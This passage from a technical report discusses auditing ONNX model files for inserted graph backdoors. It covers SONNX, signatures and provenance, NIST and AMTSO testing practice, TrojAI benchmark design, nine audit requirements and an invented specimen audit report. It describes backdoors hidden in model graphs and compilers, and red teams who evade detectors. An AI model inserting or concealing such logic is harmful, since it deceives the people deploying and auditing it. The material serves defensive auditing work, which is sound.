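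A working group called SONNX (Safe ONNX) is developing a profile of the format for safety-critical systems. Its members include Airbus and Thales, according to Critical Software's *Dependable AI*. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) notes that ONNX lacks a formal semantics, a mathematically exact definition of what every graph means. SONNX wants to remove this basic obstacle to proofs about models, because a proof based on one reading of an ambiguous definition may not hold for a runtime based on another.

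*Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a collection of specifications and code that grew out of SONNX, illustrates the group's approach. It describes each operator in words, formulas and examples, then defines it mathematically and provides a program with a proof that the program meets the definition. Developers could test faster implementations against this code.

The work is at an early stage. Jenn, in *SONNX*, announced initial results for a conference in 2026. According to ONNX's *Working Groups*, working groups are temporary and submit their proposals to ONNX's permanent groups for approval. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) calls the profile promising but says its practical use depends on qualified tools for importing and exporting models. The helicopter project used standard ONNX instead.

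Exact definitions would help an auditor prove what a flagged block computes, but not whether the block belongs in the model. A backdoor built from precisely defined operators is still a backdoor. None of the technical schemes sets a test for inserted logic, and they differ in what they do cover:

| Scheme | Who made the file | Whether it changed | What its graph does |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMS signature | Identifies the signer | Yes, since signing | No |
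| SLSA provenance | Describes the build | Yes, if checked against the recorded hash | No |
| Bill of materials | Lists components and their sources | Only if it includes hashes | No |
| ONNX checker | No | No | Checks the format only |
| SONNX profile | No | No | Defines what operators compute |

### Whether a signed file still needs inspection

Some researchers regard provenance as the main defence. Schulz and colleagues conclude that protection against graph backdoors will ultimately require mandatory signatures and public integrity records. Clifford and colleagues called for provenance after building their compiler backdoor. If the source code, exporter and compiler are all known and trustworthy, the graph should contain no inserted logic. A signature check also gives an exact answer, whereas nobody has measured how often graph scanners are wrong.

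A signature only identifies the supplier, who may be the attacker or may have unknowingly signed a file from a compromised exporter. HiddenLayer, which helped write the OMS specification and sells a model scanner, asks in its announcement whether signed models still need scanning. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US government research programme on backdoors, states that no single safeguard is sufficient. It recommends combining provenance checks with careful data sourcing, filtering while the model runs, and continuous monitoring.

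Much of the disagreement depends on whom the buyer already trusts. If a company deploys a model from its own export server, a valid signature provides most of the assurance it needs. If the file comes from an anonymous account on a model hub, the signature shows only that the account's owner signed it, and the buyer has to rely almost entirely on inspection. An audit should check provenance first because the check is easy and exact, but somebody still has to inspect the graph before it is first signed. Otherwise, a file that already contains inserted logic will pass the signature check.

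### How NIST tests forensic tools

NIST tests the tools that investigators use to copy and search computer disks because the results of a forensic analysis must be admissible in court. The tools must therefore be accurate, reliable, repeatable, peer reviewed and generally accepted (NIST, 2004).

NIST's *Methodology Overview* (2017) divides forensic work into functions, such as copying a disk, preventing changes to the original and searching for text. For each function, NIST and law-enforcement staff write a specification with requirements and test cases, then publish it for comment. NIST then obtains a tool, selects the test cases that suit its features, runs them and writes a report. The tool's vendor and a committee of law-enforcement representatives review the report before the Department of Homeland Security publishes it.

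This approach suits the parts of a graph audit that have a known right answer. A tester can check that a disk-copying tool produces an exact copy. Likewise, a tester could add one harmless node to a clean graph and check whether a diff tool lists it. Another test could check whether a tool that traces inputs also looks inside the branches of an If operator. Each of these functions could have its own specification and test cases.

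A specification for deciding whether a node is malicious is much harder to write. A backdoor and an undocumented adjustment of the scores may use the same operators, so the right answer depends partly on facts outside the file. A standard based on NIST's approach could be used to certify that a tool reliably finds added nodes, but a person would still have to judge whether those nodes are malicious.

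### What anti-malware tests demand

Vendors of security software have an interest in how testers measure their products. AMTSO, an organisation of vendors and test laboratories, published its *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) to help keep testing fair. The tester must announce a plan at least five business days in advance that states the purpose, method, product versions, settings and scoring. The plan must also explain where the samples come from and how the tester will confirm that they are correctly classified.

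The published results must state the exact product versions, who paid for the test and any material conflicts of interest. The method must be detailed enough for an experienced tester to run a similar test. The tester keeps the evidence, and vendors who formally take part can check how the tester configured their product and publish comments. These vendors must disclose whether the product they submit differs from the one customers receive, because they might otherwise prepare a special version that does unusually well.

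A buyer could reasonably ask the same questions about any accuracy figure for a model scanner. But AMTSO expressly does not assure that results are accurate, and a tester could follow every step and still choose unrepresentative samples. The standard also covers product comparisons, whereas a graph audit usually examines one file. The closest equivalent to a vendor's comment would be a reply from the publisher or the exporter's maintainers, who may be able to explain a flagged node. AMTSO's *Documents* includes guidance from September 2026 on testing security products for AI agents, but none of the titles there mentions model file scanners.

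An audit standard would need a separate test for false alarms. AV-Comparatives (2024), a test laboratory, runs products on clean files that it collects independently. It can't count every false alarm a product would raise worldwide, so it compares products on the same set of files. A product with 15 false alarms on the set is probably more prone to them than one with two. The laboratory tolerates ten before lowering a product's score. A tester of model scanners would need a similar collection of clean files from many exporters and optimisers.

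AMTSO's *Sample Selection for Testing* (2012) also recommends fresh samples, because a user is less likely to encounter a five-year-old Trojan than a new one. Testers of graph scanners can't follow this advice for malicious graph files, since nobody has publicly confirmed one outside research, but they can include clean files exported from current versions of the common tools.

### The missing benchmark

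TrojAI is the largest public effort to test backdoor detectors. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, launched it in 2019, and NIST ran the tests. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 28 datasets covering models for images, text, simple games, malware detection and general language tasks. None of the dataset names refers to altered graphs, and Reese and colleagues confirm that they left out architectural backdoors.

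Their first reason is that the programme was about backdoors hidden in weights, which they consider stealthier. Their second is that a buyer can detect a changed architecture fairly easily, because most models use well-known published designs and any departure would need a justification. The second reason is persuasive if the buyer has readable source code for a standard model, but much less so for an exported file, because optimisers and quantisers routinely cause hundreds of departures from the published design.

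In their survey, Childress and colleagues write that TrojAI's round 15, which they date to 2024, turned to structural backdoors in the graph. NIST's list contradicts this. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2023) identifies the object-detection dataset of February 2023 as round 13, which makes round 15 a question-answering dataset from August 2023. Childress and colleagues are more reliable when they say that benchmarks such as BackdoorBench mostly cover data and weights, with little on altered graphs or compilers.

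TrojAI can't provide error rates for graph audits, but its test design is worth copying. NIST divided each collection of models into three parts. It gave the first part to research teams to develop their detectors. It kept the second on its own computers, where teams could submit a detector about every 12 hours and see its score. With so many attempts, a team could gradually tune its detector to the hidden models, so NIST held back a third part to measure how much of the improvement was genuine. A vendor that reports accuracy on the files it used to write its signatures hasn't tested them on held-back files.

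Labels can also be wrong. In a message to participants, NIST reported that a software bug had left four models in round 1 labelled as poisoned although they contained no trigger. Two were in the training data and two in the test data, and a perfect detector would have been scored as wrong on them. Whoever builds a benchmark of altered graphs would need to run every supposedly backdoored file and confirm that its behaviour changes.

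TrojAI first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes severely. If a detector gives a clean model a probability *p* of containing a backdoor, the penalty is −ln(1 − *p*), which is 2.3 for *p* = 0.9, 4.6 for *p* = 0.99 and infinite for *p* = 1. Research teams therefore spent considerable time adjusting their probabilities and learned to cap them. The programme later switched to AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models. AUC is not enough for an audit, because the report has to state the false-positive rate at the threshold the auditor used.

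### Nine requirements

No standards body appears to have adopted the following requirements as a set, but each is supported by a precedent or by a failure that researchers have documented.

1. The report states its scope. NIST tests forensic tools one function at a time, and AMTSO requires a stated purpose and a method that fits it. A certificate from the Batch Isolation Checker, for instance, means "no leaks between users", not "no inserted logic found".

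2. It names the reference and gives its hash. The graph diffs that Schulz and colleagues recommend are only as trustworthy as the baseline. If there was no reference, the report has to say so.

3. It records tool versions and settings. AMTSO requires version details for every product it covers. For a graph audit, the record should also include the operator-set versions and the normalisation rules, since both affect what a diff shows.

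4. Somebody else can repeat the work. NIST expects repeatable results from forensic tools, and AMTSO asks for a method that another experienced tester could follow. An auditor who uses a language model to review nodes should save the prompt, the model's version and its answers, because a second run may give a different opinion.

5. It gives error rates from a labelled set that includes optimised clean files. AV-Comparatives' clean collection is the precedent. A scanner tested only on untouched exports will appear more precise than it is. Reese and colleagues also found that detectors developed for one kind of model often fail on another, which is a reason to report rates separately for image and language models.

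6. People who know the detector have tried to defeat it. Checkers for malicious circuits had perfect scores on a standard collection until researchers who understood them designed circuits that they missed. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated red team, which attacks their own systems to find weaknesses, or a certification body to test models before critical use. The report should give this result separately from the ordinary detection rate.

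7. Files or parts that the tool could not analyse get their own verdict. AMTSO considers it unfair to include results from unfinished tests without clearly marking them. In the Batch Isolation Checker study, counting the many files without a verdict as clean would have made the results look far more reassuring.

8. Every conversion requires a fresh audit, because it can change what the model computes. A signature check helps to enforce this rule, because the old signature won't match the converted file.

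9. A digital signature ties the report to the exact file. Without one, a supplier could attach a favourable report to a different version. An OMS manifest can cover several related files, so an auditor could put the hashes of the model and the report in one manifest and sign them together.

The fifth requirement is the most expensive. Suppose a scanner flags none of *n* clean files. The highest false-positive rate *f* that is still consistent with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

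(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *f* ≈ 3/*n*.

A scanner that raises no false alarms on 300 clean files could still have a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Because tampering is probably rare, a useful scanner may need a rate nearer one in 10,000, and demonstrating that would take about 30,000 clean files without a false alarm. These figures assume that the files are independent, and ten quantised copies of the same model provide much less evidence than ten different models.

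### A specimen report

The file in this example is a copy of the five-node classifier with one extra node. All the names, hashes and results, including the error rates, are invented. The report does not call the extra node a backdoor, since the auditor has no evidence of what the node computes.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| File | petnet-2.1.onnx, received on 1 December 2026. SHA-256: 7c41…d2e8 (a real report would give all 64 characters). The weights are inside the file. |
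| Scope | Whether the graph contains operations that the published five-node architecture does not account for. The audit does not cover poisoned training data, the runtime or compiled versions. |
| Reference | The auditor's own export from the publisher's source code and weights for release 2.1, made after reviewing the source code. SHA-256: 05ba…91f3. |
| Tools and settings | GraphCompare 1.4 with normalisation rules 1 to 6; ONNX 1.23.0; operator set 17 in both files; weights compared exactly. |
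| Repeatability | A second auditor ran the saved commands on another computer and got the same list of differences. |
| Error rates | Image classifiers only. Of 640 clean files, 420 of them optimised or quantised, GraphCompare could not analyse 40 and flagged 9 of the other 600 (1.5%). It found the added nodes in 188 of 200 altered files (94%). |
| Test by informed adversaries | Two researchers with access to GraphCompare's code and rules made 50 more altered files. GraphCompare detected 41 (82%). |
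| Findings | All five reference nodes and all 482 learned numbers match. One extra node, ScoreAdjust, reads the photograph and Gemm's two scores and produces the final scores. |
| Verdict on the architecture | The file contains an operation that the published architecture does not account for. |
| Verdict on ScoreAdjust | Not analysed. It is a custom operator, and the supplier has not provided its code. |
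| Validity | This file only. Any optimisation, quantisation, conversion or compilation requires a fresh audit. |
| Digital signature | The auditor, audit@example.org, signed a manifest with the SHA-256 hashes of this report and petnet-2.1.onnx. |
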